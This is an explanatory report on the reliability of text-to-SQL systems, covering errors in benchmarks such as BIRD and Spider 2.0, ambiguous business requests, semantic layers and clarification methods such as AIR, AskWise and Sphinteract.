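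Evaluation software can mark a correct query wrong when a question has several acceptable answers. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a list of customers, which could reasonably return names, ID numbers or both. Most evaluation software accepts only one reference query. These programs also differ in how they treat column sets, row order and empty results, so the same query can pass in one and fail in another.

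A wrong reference query can cause both problems at once. The reference queries for four BIRD questions left out a necessary `DISTINCT` and so counted some things more than once. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier paper by the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues), found that the OpenSearch-SQL system had made the same mistake and received credit for all four. Another system, CHESS, lost credit on the same four questions because its results differed from the faulty references.

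### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Jin and Zhu checked the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the BIRD benchmark, and found errors in 263 of them (52.8%). An AI agent first tested each question and its reference query against the database and wrote a report. Two researchers then independently checked every case the agent flagged, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The team also searched the remaining questions for errors that followed the same patterns, and included errors from an earlier audit. They did not fully review every unflagged question, so they probably missed some errors.

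The team's two papers give different rates for Spider 2.0-Snow because they examined different versions of it. Both cover the 121 questions with public reference queries. The earlier paper found errors in 80 of them (66.1%), using a version from before July 13, 2025, when the benchmark's developers rewrote ambiguous questions. The later paper found errors in 76 (62.8%), using the version of August 20, 2025. The developers updated the reference queries again in October 2025, so neither rate describes the current benchmark. On the August version, a system could score 90% on these 121 questions only by matching the reference on at least 64 of the 76 faulty ones.

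These audits also count errors other than wrong reference queries. In BIRD Mini-Dev, 78 of the 263 faulty questions were ambiguous, and some of those had no other problem. When Jin and Zhu corrected a separate random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's larger development set, they changed something in 48 and rewrote the reference query in 41, which gives a better idea of how often the query itself is wrong.

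The most common problem in both benchmarks was a poor understanding of the data. Four reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow contained a form of fan-out because they did not remove repeated rows. In BIRD, one database lists both schools and school districts, and some reference queries included districts in the answers to questions about schools. Other mistakes came from a lack of subject knowledge. For example, one reference query used enrollment from kindergarten through grade 12 to answer a question about grades 1 through 12.

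These corrections changed the leaderboard considerably. Jin and Zhu ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions, and 12 scored higher on the corrected version. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

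Each of the 100 questions is worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily swap ranks. The changes in individual verdicts are more informative. On average, the corrections changed 16.4 answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so about a quarter of the verdicts changed for a net gain of only 8.4 points. The researchers had also clarified 19 of the questions, which may have improved some systems' answers, so a changed verdict doesn't always mean the earlier scoring was wrong.

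The original scores therefore overstated the number of errors for most of these systems. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces over two-thirds of apparent failures on three benchmarks to flawed reference answers. But some wrong queries also passed the test, and a user would not expect these errors.

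### Longer data pipelines

Benchmarks for longer tasks have similar problems. ELT-Bench tests whether an agent can build a whole data pipeline that collects data from several sources, loads them into a warehouse and transforms them into tables for analysis. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran ELT-Bench's 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent loaded the data correctly in 96 tasks, but only 46 of the 203 final tables (22.66%) passed the benchmark's checks.

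The researchers then examined 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables that failed. Of these, 67 (82.7%) involved at least one fault in the benchmark, but 55 of those 67 also involved a mistake by the agent. The other 12 failed purely because of the benchmark.

Of the 660 mismatched columns, the researchers attributed 218 (33.0%) to the benchmark and 442 (67.0%) to the agent. Most of the benchmark's faults were overly strict comparisons. In one column, the agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441 and the benchmark expected 4.41, which is the same rate as a percentage. The agent's mistakes included faulty logic in 221 columns and the wrong type of join in 157.

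After the researchers relaxed the comparisons and removed 30 columns with unreliable answers, 66 tables (32.51%) passed. A second agent program using the same model also reached 66, up from 41. About two-thirds of the tables still failed, though a single wrong column is enough to fail a table.

The 442 column failures attributed to the agent are about 20% of the 2,202 columns that the researchers could compare. These were mostly silent errors, since the pipeline had run and filled the tables. But 20% may be too high, because three engineers reviewed 15 columns that had failed both the original and the revised checks and judged 7 to be equivalent to the expected answer. The rate for current models could also be much lower, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old and its predecessor in this test, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had passed only 1% of the tables.

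### The missing measurement

No one has yet measured the rate of silent errors on real requests inside organizations. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to everyday use. It tested models on a working database with 25 tables and more than 27,000 users. Ten astronomers wrote 89 of the 110 questions, and the other 21 came from training workshops. An SQL expert wrote the reference queries.

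Claude Opus 4.6 returned exactly the right set of rows for 97% of the simple questions, but only 44% of the medium and 59% of the hard ones. The remaining cases include queries that crashed as well as silent errors. The astronomers knew they were writing test questions and had to choose ones the database could answer. People at work sometimes ask for things their data can't show, and an agent may return a number anyway.

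To measure the rate inside a company, researchers could take a random sample of logged requests and ask the person who made each one what they meant. An analyst would then work out the answer without seeing the AI system's result. The rate would be the number of silent errors divided by the number of results the system delivered, including those nobody questioned.

Even this would not settle every case. When Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to write their own queries for the 30 columns with unreliable answers, any two engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns on average. Those columns were unusually unclear, but business terms can be unclear too. Real requests may also include more routine totals than the benchmarks do, so the true rate of silent errors could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

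## Ambiguous requests and unwritten business rules

A model can write flawless SQL for the wrong question, because a request often leaves out something the query needs. Coding skill is becoming less of an obstacle. Plotly, which sells analytics software, reports in *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* that four current models pass all 43 items of a data-analysis exam. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that people first form an intention and then put it into words. A text-to-SQL system translates the words, so even a perfect translation fails if the words don't convey the whole intention.

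### Three readings of "total revenue"

Suppose the shop's owner asks, "What is our total revenue?" The `orders` table supports three defensible answers:

| Reading | Filter | Orders counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | $270 |
| All but pending orders | `status <> 'pending' OR status IS NULL` | 1, 3, 4 | $220 |
| Completed orders only | `status = 'completed'` | 1, 3 | $180 |

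A sales manager who wants to know how much customers have ordered would count every order, while an accountant might count only completed ones. The middle reading makes sense if the $40 order came from an older system that didn't record a status, and the shop delivered it long ago.

The highest figure is 50% above the lowest, and nothing in the table shows which one the owner wants. All three queries are correct SQL, so a reviewer who looks only for coding mistakes will approve any of them. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, reports that models tend to "force an answer" to requests like this. They pick one interpretation and write a working query for it when they should ask or decline.

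### Words, databases and rules

Sometimes the wording of a request is ambiguous. If a shop sold 300 mugs at $5 and 40 lamps at $60, its best-selling product is the mug by units and the lamp by revenue ($2,400 against $1,500). The person who asked can easily clarify which measure they meant.

Other requests seem clear until someone looks at the database. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the capacity of the O2 Arena, where the database has separate columns for seated and standing capacity. It can also be unclear which tables to use. If one table holds people's names and email addresses and another holds their postal addresses, a request for "names and addresses" may or may not need a join.

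At large companies, it can be unclear which table a request refers to. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) quotes an employee who spent "tons of time" working out how similar tables differed. Some included logged-out users and some didn't, which would change a count of users.

The third source of trouble is a rule that people in an organization follow but that the system has never seen. Tian and colleagues report that Li Auto's definition of "Net New Leads" counts each customer account once and includes only records with a particular marker, although the name suggests a simple count of potential customers. Li Auto's researchers had this rule in writing and gave it to their model. In many organizations such a rule is unwritten and known only to the analysts, and no model could work it out from the name.

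Asking the user helps less with unwritten rules. A new employee who requests the number of net new leads probably wants the official figure but may not know that it has a special definition, so someone who knows the definition has to supply it.

### How researchers classify ambiguous questions

Bhaskar and colleagues built AmbiQT, a benchmark of more than 3,000 questions that each have two valid queries. It covers four types of ambiguity:

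| Type | Questions | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Column | 1,240 | Which of two similar columns to use |
| Table | 1,417 | Which of two similar tables to use |
| Join | 288 | Whether the answer needs a second table |
| Precomputed aggregate | 101 | Whether to calculate a total or read a stored one |

The researchers created these cases by changing the databases in Spider, an older benchmark. For column ambiguity, for example, they asked ChatGPT for two synonyms of a column's name and replaced the column with two new columns. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the ambiguity therefore comes from the database's design, not the question's wording.

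Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, concentrated on language. Their benchmark has three types of ambiguity:

- **Scope:** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym, or only for the activities that all gyms share.
- **Attachment:** In a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire" contract, the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
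- **Vagueness:** A question about a banking institution may refer to the bank, the branch or both.

Vagueness overlaps with the types of ambiguity in AmbiQT. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) illustrates vagueness with a question about "required experience" in a database that has both a minimum and a preferred number of years. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) treats AmbiQT's column and table types as forms of vagueness.

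Saparina and Lapata also give a formal definition. Let *f*(*s*) be the set of queries that fit a question *s* on a given database, counting queries that return the same result as one. The question is ambiguous if

|*f*(*s*)| ≥ 2

Under this definition, ambiguity depends on the data. If all four of the shop's orders were completed, every reading of "total revenue" would return $270, and the question would count as unambiguous until the first pending order arrived. The definition also excludes uncertainty about how to handle missing values, which accounts for the whole difference between $220 and $180 in the shop example.

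*AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Alibaba that uses a broader classification. Its seven types of ambiguity fall into two groups, depending on whether the problem lies in matching the question to the database or in what the model has to infer.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database | AmbiSchema: which table or column? | "Oldest user" by age or by registration date |
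| Database | AmbiValue: how does the database write this value? | "New York City" stored as "NYC" |
| Database | AmbiIntent: which operation? | "Users by registration date", sorted, grouped or filtered |
| Model | AmbiSource: database or general knowledge? | "Players taller than Michael Jordan" |
| Model | AmbiContext: which details are missing? | "Exchange rate" with no currencies or date |
| Model | AmbiFallacy: is the question's premise false? | Participants in an event that never took place |
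| Model | AmbiRef: how exact is the time or place? | "After the 2018 World Cup", meaning after the final or after 2018 |

None of the three classifications has a type for an organization's own rules, and "total revenue" fits none of them well. AmbiQT doesn't cover the question because the shop's data has only one column of amounts and the calculation needs no join. AmbiSQL's category for missing context comes closest.

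The benchmark questions are also simpler than real requests. *ARCS* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks because each question has at most one ambiguity, with two or three readings, and because researchers invented or altered the databases to create it. One request can easily contain several ambiguities. In "Show me the top performers from last year", an example from Qiu, Li and colleagues, "last year" could be based on today's date, the company's fiscal year or the dates in the data. "Top" could refer to sales, performance ratings or customer satisfaction, so there are at least nine possible queries.

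Estimates of how often people ask ambiguous questions depend on the definition of ambiguity. Bhaskar and colleagues cite one study that found up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database were underspecified, and another that found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries.

### A test of 107 business questions

*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, published December 1, 2026) shows how much unwritten rules can matter. Sikaria's team put 107 questions from their own company to a data agent more than 150 times, changing only the background information it received. The questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts. A program compared each answer with a known answer calculated from a frozen copy of the data. Counts had to match exactly, and amounts had to be within 0.5%.

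One question was how much sales pipeline, or potential business, a conference had influenced. An agent that had only the table definitions returned a figure 4.4 times the correct one. It was missing three rules that the marketing team knew:

1. A customer account counts once, even if it sent several people.
2. Deals that already existed before the conference don't count.
3. People who registered but stayed away don't count.

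These errors multiply when they occur together. Suppose an account has a $10,000 deal from before the conference and a $20,000 deal from after it, and three of its employees registered but only two attended. Adding both deals for each registered employee gives 3 × $30,000 = $90,000. Counting only attendees reduces the total to $60,000, and leaving out the older deal then reduces it to $40,000. Counting the account once, rather than once per attendee, gives the correct figure of $20,000.

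A careful analyst might have guessed the first rule, since breaking it causes a fan-out. The second is a business decision. Another company could reasonably credit a conference with reviving an older deal, so better reasoning alone would not have led the agent to the right answer.

The results depended heavily on the kind of information the agent received:

| Information given to the agent | All 107 questions | 61 questions that need a join |
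|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology (a formal map of business concepts) | 44% at most | 18% at most |
| Metric definitions mined from analysts' past queries | 83% | 82% |

A metric is a figure that a business tracks, such as revenue or active users. Sikaria's team used software to extract metric definitions from the log of their analysts' queries, and checked them against the company's data. Judging by the percentages, correct answers rose from 34 to 89, and 43 of the 55 additional correct answers were to questions that need a join. Metrics written as SQL scored 84%, compared with 75% for the same logic in English, and the whole gap came from questions with joins. SQL states exactly which rows to match and count, while an English description can leave this open.

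These scores don't measure the rate of silent errors, because the test counted refusals as wrong answers. There is also reason to doubt that other companies would see the same improvement. Sikaria has written on Atlan's blog as a staff member, and *Context & Chaos*, the newsletter that published the test, recruits subscribers on Atlan's website. Atlan benefits from a finding that context matters more than the choice of model, because it sells software that supplies AI agents with business context, including Context Engineering Studio, which it promotes in *Activate 2026*. Sikaria's team also wrote the semantic views that did badly, and a specialist in that method might have written better ones.

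The choice of questions may also have helped. Many came from dashboards and earlier requests to analysts, so the query log could easily have contained queries that already answered them. If so, the 83% partly measures how well the agent reused existing answers. Such reuse is useful at work, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the agent handles new questions.

### Shared metric definitions

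Many companies try to solve the problem with a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping between business concepts and the tables and columns of a database. The shop could define revenue in its semantic layer as the sum of `amount` over completed orders. Everyone who asked for total revenue would then get $180.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms of semantic layer. In one, the model chooses a metric and ordinary software writes the SQL, so the model can't omit a filter the metric requires, though it can still choose the wrong metric. In the other, the model reads the definitions in a document and writes the SQL itself. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested a short document of definitions with 100 questions about a retail dataset. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4,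 scored between 45.5% and 50.5% without the document and about 68% with it. Both researchers work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer.

Evidence from sources with no product to sell supports the same conclusion, but it comes from older models. The BIRD benchmark supplies a hint with each question, such as the meaning of a business term. According to figures that Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite, the hints raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89% and that of human experts from 72.37% to 92.96%. The experts gained just as much, which suggests that the questions lacked information. However, a hint written for one question helps more directly than a general list of definitions, and some of BIRD's hints are wrong, such as one that equated the most races with the highest round number.

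*Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the drug company GSK, tested GPT-4 on drug safety questions with and without a document explaining the business context. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe what appears to be the same study, although they credit it to Bayer, and report that accuracy on 60 questions rose from 8.3% to 78.3% with the document.

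Giving a model the definitions doesn't guarantee that it will follow every rule. In *GROUND* (2026), Pillai, an engineer at Cox Automotive, tested a model on invented car-dealer data, giving it exact metric definitions. It used the metrics correctly, but on 35–47% of questions it ignored limits on which dealers' data the user could see. A regional manager could therefore have received a national total. Pillai's own system checks each query for the required filters before running it, and it eliminated these errors. This result somewhat overstates the system's performance, because Pillai used the same checks to correct the queries and to score them. The system was less reliable at recognizing when a metric was undefined, even with the strongest model.

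A semantic layer may also change how a system fails. Rumiantsau and Fokeev recount a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which systems with a semantic layer usually failed by declining to answer, while systems that wrote SQL directly failed by confidently returning wrong numbers. For someone worried about silent errors, that difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### Past queries as a source of rules

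The strongest evidence against Sikaria's result comes from *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the company's internal data agent. Anthropic gave the agent access to thousands of SQL files from earlier analyses and confirmed that it read them before answering, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, the files contained the answer, but the agent failed to connect it with the question.

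Anthropic also had a model write metric definitions from the company's tables and query logs, which resembles the method that did best in Sikaria's test. The definitions looked plausible but kept the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and they worked less well than a smaller set curated by people. Reference documents and written instructions for the agent worked much better. Accuracy never exceeded 21% without these instructions and was consistently above 95% with them. Anthropic sells the model involved, but it has little commercial reason to invent a failed experiment.

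The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's agent had to search thousands of raw files, while Sikaria's received definitions that software had already extracted and checked. Overlap between the log and the test questions could also explain some of the difference.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that the choice of past queries matters. Its agent uses them to learn which tables people usually join, but Emma Tang, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that the full query history is "not really helpful" because so much of it is trivial. Her team prioritizes the queries behind official dashboards and executive reports, where analysts took care to choose the right calculation.

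*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026), a paper from the University of Southern California and Amazon, describes a system that used about 500,000 past queries to map the connections among 240 undocumented Amazon tables. In a test with 35 questions, two data engineers preferred the system's queries to those of a simpler search method by 70% to 10%. Both methods had the same generated descriptions of the tables, so the comparison mainly shows that the map helped the system find the right tables. On a public benchmark, 95.7% of the system's queries ran without an error, against 60.8% for the simpler method, though a query that runs can still be wrong. That benchmark has no query logs, so the researchers built the map from its documentation instead.

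### Old mistakes and outdated definitions

A query log records what analysts did, including their mistakes. Suppose Ben's account is a test account, and an analyst forgot to exclude it from a revenue query that ten colleagues then copied. The log would contain eleven examples of the wrong rule and perhaps one of the right rule. A system that favors common patterns would learn the mistake. Akgül and colleagues' system, for instance, gives more weight to joins that appear more often.

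Sikaria's test could have missed this problem. His team checked the correct answers against dashboards the company already trusted. If a dashboard and the analysts' queries shared a mistake, the agent would have received credit for repeating it.

Business definitions also change. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that used to subtract refunds from revenue in the month it paid them and now subtracts them from the month of the original sale. If a customer bought something for $100 in January and returned it in February, the sale adds $100 to January's revenue under the old definition and nothing under the new one. Until someone returns a January purchase in a later month, a query based on the old definition gives the right figure for January, so comparing results won't show that the query is out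 of date.

The researchers tested 192 combinations of queries and definitions and found 144 in which the query did not follow the definition. In 63 of those (44%), the query still returned the right figure on the current data. An outdated query can therefore easily pass a check against today's numbers, though the 44% is not an estimate for real companies because the researchers wrote the test cases themselves.

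Written definitions go out of date too. The accuracy of Anthropic's agent fell from about 95% to about 65% in one month because its documents no longer matched the company's changing data. The company now keeps the documents alongside the code that builds its tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't include an update to the documents. Claude can draft a definition, but a person has to take responsibility for it.

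When a definition changes, some old queries should be kept because someone may need to reproduce last year's report under last year's rules. The system therefore has to identify which version of the definition the user wants.

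## Asking the user before answering

Written definitions can settle what a company means by revenue, but not always what one person wants from a particular request. The simplest remedy is for the system to ask. Before adding anything up, it could ask the shop's owner whether pending orders count. The reply would show whether the owner meant the $270 total or one of the two lower ones. People who write queries for others often need to ask such questions too. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a set of 2,459 conversations between users and SQL experts, 31.9% of which included a request that needed clarification.

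A system that asks the user questions has to decide whether a question is necessary, what to ask, and when to stop. It returns silent errors if it asks too rarely, but people may stop reading the questions carefully if it asks too often.

### From several readings to one question

A common procedure generates several readings of the request and a query for each. The system runs the queries and groups the readings whose queries return the same result. If there is only one group, it returns that result without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user about a choice that separates the groups, such as whether pending orders count. The reply rules out some readings, and the system repeats the process with the rest.

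The procedure depends on finding the different readings, but a model asked to list several tends to produce slight variations on its first one. *Probing Ambiguity*, by researchers at Capital One, addresses this problem with a system called AIR. One AI agent states the most likely reading. A second agent receives it and looks for a different reading that the wording also supports. The second agent repeats this search, excluding all earlier readings, until it finds no more or the total reaches five. AIR then runs a query for each reading and drops any reading whose result duplicates another's.

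In one example, a user asks for "$150 wellness programs and day spas". There are two results if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. AIR describes both readings along with their results and asks which one the user meant. Seeing the results could help people who can't read SQL choose. The shop's owner may not understand the condition `status <> 'pending'` but may know that the shop can't have taken $270. But some users might pick the figure they want to see.

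The second agent helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 find more of the expected results on the AMBROSIA benchmark. The model found 69.7% of them when the researchers only told it to list several interpretations, and 81.8% as part of AIR.

A system can resolve some ambiguities without asking the user. *Soma-SQL* (Somayajula, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do this by using a synthetic query log and running test queries on the database. Looking at the data can reveal that a column contains "NYC" instead of "New York City", but not whether the owner counts pending orders as revenue.

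### Choosing the most informative question

When several questions are possible, a system can compare them by expected information gain, the amount of uncertainty that each one should remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each reading. Two equally likely readings have an entropy of one bit, and a single certain reading has an entropy of zero. The gain from a question is then:

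expected information gain = H before the question − expected H after the reply

Suppose a model gives "total revenue" a probability of 0.5 of meaning all orders, 0.25 of meaning all but pending orders, and 0.25 of meaning completed orders only. The entropy is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 bits. The system could ask about the pending order or about the order with no status:

| Question | If yes | If no | Expected entropy afterward | Gain |
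|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do pending orders count? | One reading left (0 bits) | Two equally likely readings (1 bit) | (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Do orders with no status count? | Two readings, one twice as likely (0.92 bits) | One reading left (0 bits) | (0.75 × 0.92) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.69 | 0.81 bits |

The question about pending orders is better because its two answers are equally likely. If the system starts with it, the owner will answer 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.75 if it starts with the other. A single question that offered all three totals would provide the full 1.5 bits of information, but lists of options quickly become long. The request for last year's top performers, for instance, had at least nine readings.

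Qiu, Li and colleagues built their 2025 system around this measure. The system compares the candidate queries piece by piece, asks the user about the difference with the highest expected gain, and drops the queries that conflict with the reply. It stops when one query's probability passes a threshold or nothing is left to clarify.

The researchers tested the method on 290 questions from the Spider benchmark for which the model gave every candidate query a probability below 0.7. With expected information gain, the system answered 76.6% correctly. The next best version, which treated all replies as equally likely, answered 73.4% correctly, or about nine fewer questions. A version that chose at random what to ask the user reached 70.1%. Adding the method to four existing systems raised their accuracy on Spider 2.0 by about three percentage points each, and the best of them went from 24.86% to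 27.91%. Choosing what to ask therefore improves accuracy, but it can't help when all the candidate queries are wrong.

The measure is also only as reliable as the model's probabilities. If the model gave the all-orders reading a probability of 0.9, a system with a threshold of 0.8 would return $270 without asking, which would be a silent error if the owner meant completed orders.

Chan and colleagues also object that the method ignores whether two queries do the same thing. If a model writes the all-orders query in two ways, the system may ask the owner to choose between them even though both return $270. Their own system, PleaSQLarify, first groups queries with similar effects and then uses expected information gain to choose what to ask.

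### Readings that agree only on today's data

Grouping readings by their results can also go wrong, because two readings may agree by accident. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of another request for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no amount on record. SQL's `SUM` skips missing values, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. A system such as AIR would merge the two readings and return $100. If the pending order turned out to be worth $50, one reading would return $150 and the other would still return $100.

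AskWise therefore considers possible corrections to the data as well as possible readings. In this example there are four combinations:

| Reading | Pending order worth $0 | Pending order worth $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

The system works through them in four steps:

1. It runs one reading's query on one version of the data and records the result.
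2. It asks about a choice only after finding two different results from combinations that are otherwise identical.
3. It uses the reply to rule out combinations.
4. It returns an answer once it has run all the remaining combinations and they agree.

Suppose AskWise starts with the all-orders query and gets $100 on one version of the data and $150 on the other. The two versions differ only in the amount of the pending order, so AskWise may ask about it. If the user replies that the order was worth nothing, AskWise runs the other reading, which also gives $100, and returns that figure. If the order was worth $50, the two readings give different totals, so AskWise asks which reading the user meant.

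If AskWise had first asked which reading the user meant, and the user had chosen completed orders, the missing amount would not have mattered. People can also usually say what they mean more easily than they can look up an old order, but AskWise treats every question as equally hard to answer.

To choose between questions, AskWise uses a measure that resembles expected information gain but ignores differences that don't affect the result. It links every pair of combinations with different results and prefers the question that should remove the most links. For yes-or-no results, it can sometimes identify the better of two questions before it has run everything. Suppose the user only wants to know whether revenue exceeds $100, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *a* and *b* be the results for completed orders with the pending order at $0 and $50, and let *c* and *d* be the same results for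 all orders. With *n* equally likely combinations, here four:

*n*² × (gain from asking about the reading − gain from asking about the amount) = (*a* − *d*) × (*b* − *c*)

If three runs give *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *d* = 1, the right side equals *c*, which can't be negative. So asking about the reading is at least as good as asking about the amount, whatever the fourth run would give.

### What AskWise's tests found

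Liang and colleagues tested the system on 120 generated sales tasks. Each task had two readings and three yes-or-no decisions about duplicate records, which makes 16 combinations. The researchers treated each combination in turn as correct, so every method went through 1,920 simulated conversations.

| Method | Wrong answers | Questions per conversation | Query runs per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
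| Never ask | 580 (30.2%) | 0 | 1 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| AskWise, asking at the first sign that a choice matters | 0 | 0.84 | 13.18 |
| AskWise, waiting until it knows the best question | 0 | 0.81 | 13.80 |

When the system asked about everything, 79% of its questions were irrelevant to the answer. AskWise asked none of these. It also achieved perfect accuracy, but the test made this easier because the correct combination was always one of the 16 and the simulated user always answered truthfully.

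The tasks also had yes-or-no results, such as whether there were at least six customers, which often stay the same when a count changes slightly. On a separate set of 300 tasks with full results, answering without asking was right only 38.5% of the time, and a system using the same measure asked 1.81 questions on average. A user who wants an exact figure will therefore probably be asked more questions than the table suggests.

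Waiting for the best question avoids about one question in every 40 conversations and adds an average of 0.62 query runs to each conversation. The researchers calculate that this is worthwhile if sparing the user a question is worth more than about 25 query runs. It almost certainly is on a small database, where a query takes a fraction of a second. On a large one, running more than a dozen queries for each answer could be too slow or expensive.

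The researchers also checked how easily readings that give the same results can stop doing so. They took 1,206 pairs of queries from the AmbiQT benchmark that returned the same results and swapped two values in one column. After the swap, 424 pairs (35%) returned different results. In one pair, the first query listed songs by track name and the second by composition name, and the lists matched until the swap. The 35% is not an estimate for real data, because the benchmark's similar columns are artificial and the researchers made the swaps themselves.

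This extra check matters little for a figure someone needs once, from data they have good reason to trust. It matters more for a query that runs every month, because the possible interpretations of the request may start to give different results long after the user has forgotten there was a choice.

### When a question is worth the trouble

Few requests have only one defensible answer. For *Sphinteract*, Zhao, Deep and colleagues (2024) gave 64 benchmark questions to seven computer scientists who knew SQL well. At least three of them wrote queries for each question, and the researchers added the benchmark's own query. Only five questions had queries that all returned the same table. Some differences were minor, such as which columns to show, so a system that asked about every difference would interrupt people constantly.

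A sensible rule is to ask when the harm from a wrong answer, multiplied by its probability, outweighs the inconvenience of the question. If a wrong total would waste an hour of the shop owner's time and a question takes a minute, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 60. *Probing Ambiguity* similarly recommends accepting more needless questions where errors are harmful, because a needless question adds one exchange, while a missed ambiguity silently returns a possibly wrong answer.

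AIR has a setting for this. The second agent rates its confidence in each alternative reading from 0 to 1, and the system discards those below a threshold. Recall is the share of expected results that AIR found, and precision is the share of its results that were expected:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep every alternative) | 82.7% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 (the default) | 81.8% | 70.7% |
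| 0.75 | 81.7% | 75.9% |
| 1 (reject every alternative) | 72.2% | 86.2% |

Lowering the threshold from the default to zero yields hardly any more of the expected results. The agent apparently never proposes many of the missing readings, so changing the threshold can't recover them. For example, AIR didn't detect that a question about the experience needed for a job could refer to either the minimum or the preferred number of years.

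AIR returned exactly the expected set of results for 216 of the 440 test questions (49.1%) and too many results for 145. The method in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, which always writes five queries, returned too many results for 336 questions. Some of AIR's apparent mistakes were reasonable. For example, when a user asked for venues that could accommodate 500 people, AIR searched for a capacity of at least 500, but the reference query required exactly 500.

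### Knowing when to stop

Sphinteract, a system by Zhao and colleagues, first shows the user a query and its result. If the user rejects them, the model summarizes what is already clear, reviews what is still ambiguous, and asks a multiple-choice question with a space for other answers. It then writes a new query, and the cycle can repeat up to four times.

One test question was where the first nuclear power plant of a certain type "was built and located". Sphinteract first asked whether "located" meant the country or the coordinates. After the reply, it asked whether "first" referred to the start of construction or the start of operation. The second question prevents a silent error, because choosing the earliest plant by either date would give a believable answer.

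GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by now, improved with each question, but by less each time:

| Questions allowed | Correct on KaggleDBQA | Correct on BIRD, without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 45.7% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 58.9% |

The extra attempts explain only a small part of this improvement. With four more attempts and no feedback except that its query was wrong, the model reached 36.5% on KaggleDBQA and 36.4% on BIRD.

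In another version, the model stopped asking once it judged that no ambiguity remained. It asked fewer questions, but accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.6% on KaggleDBQA and from 58.9% to 53.0% on BIRD. The model sometimes overlooked an ambiguity. Even when the wording is clear, further questions can also let the user correct other mistakes, such as a wrong table.

Sphinteract's more basic weakness as a defence against silent errors is that it asks its first question only after the user has rejected an answer, so a user who believes the first answer never sees a question. This problem couldn't arise in the main experiments because the simulated user had access to the correct query. Systems such as AIR and AskWise avoid it by checking for ambiguity before they return an answer.

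### Tests with simulated users

Researchers mostly test clarification with another AI model playing the user, because recruiting people for thousands of conversations is expensive. The best-known test of this kind, *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2025), has 900 tasks, each with an ambiguous first request and a follow-up. The researchers created the ambiguities by making requests vaguer or removing facts from the documentation. The system being tested can ask as many questions as there are known ambiguities, plus a few more to represent the user's patience.

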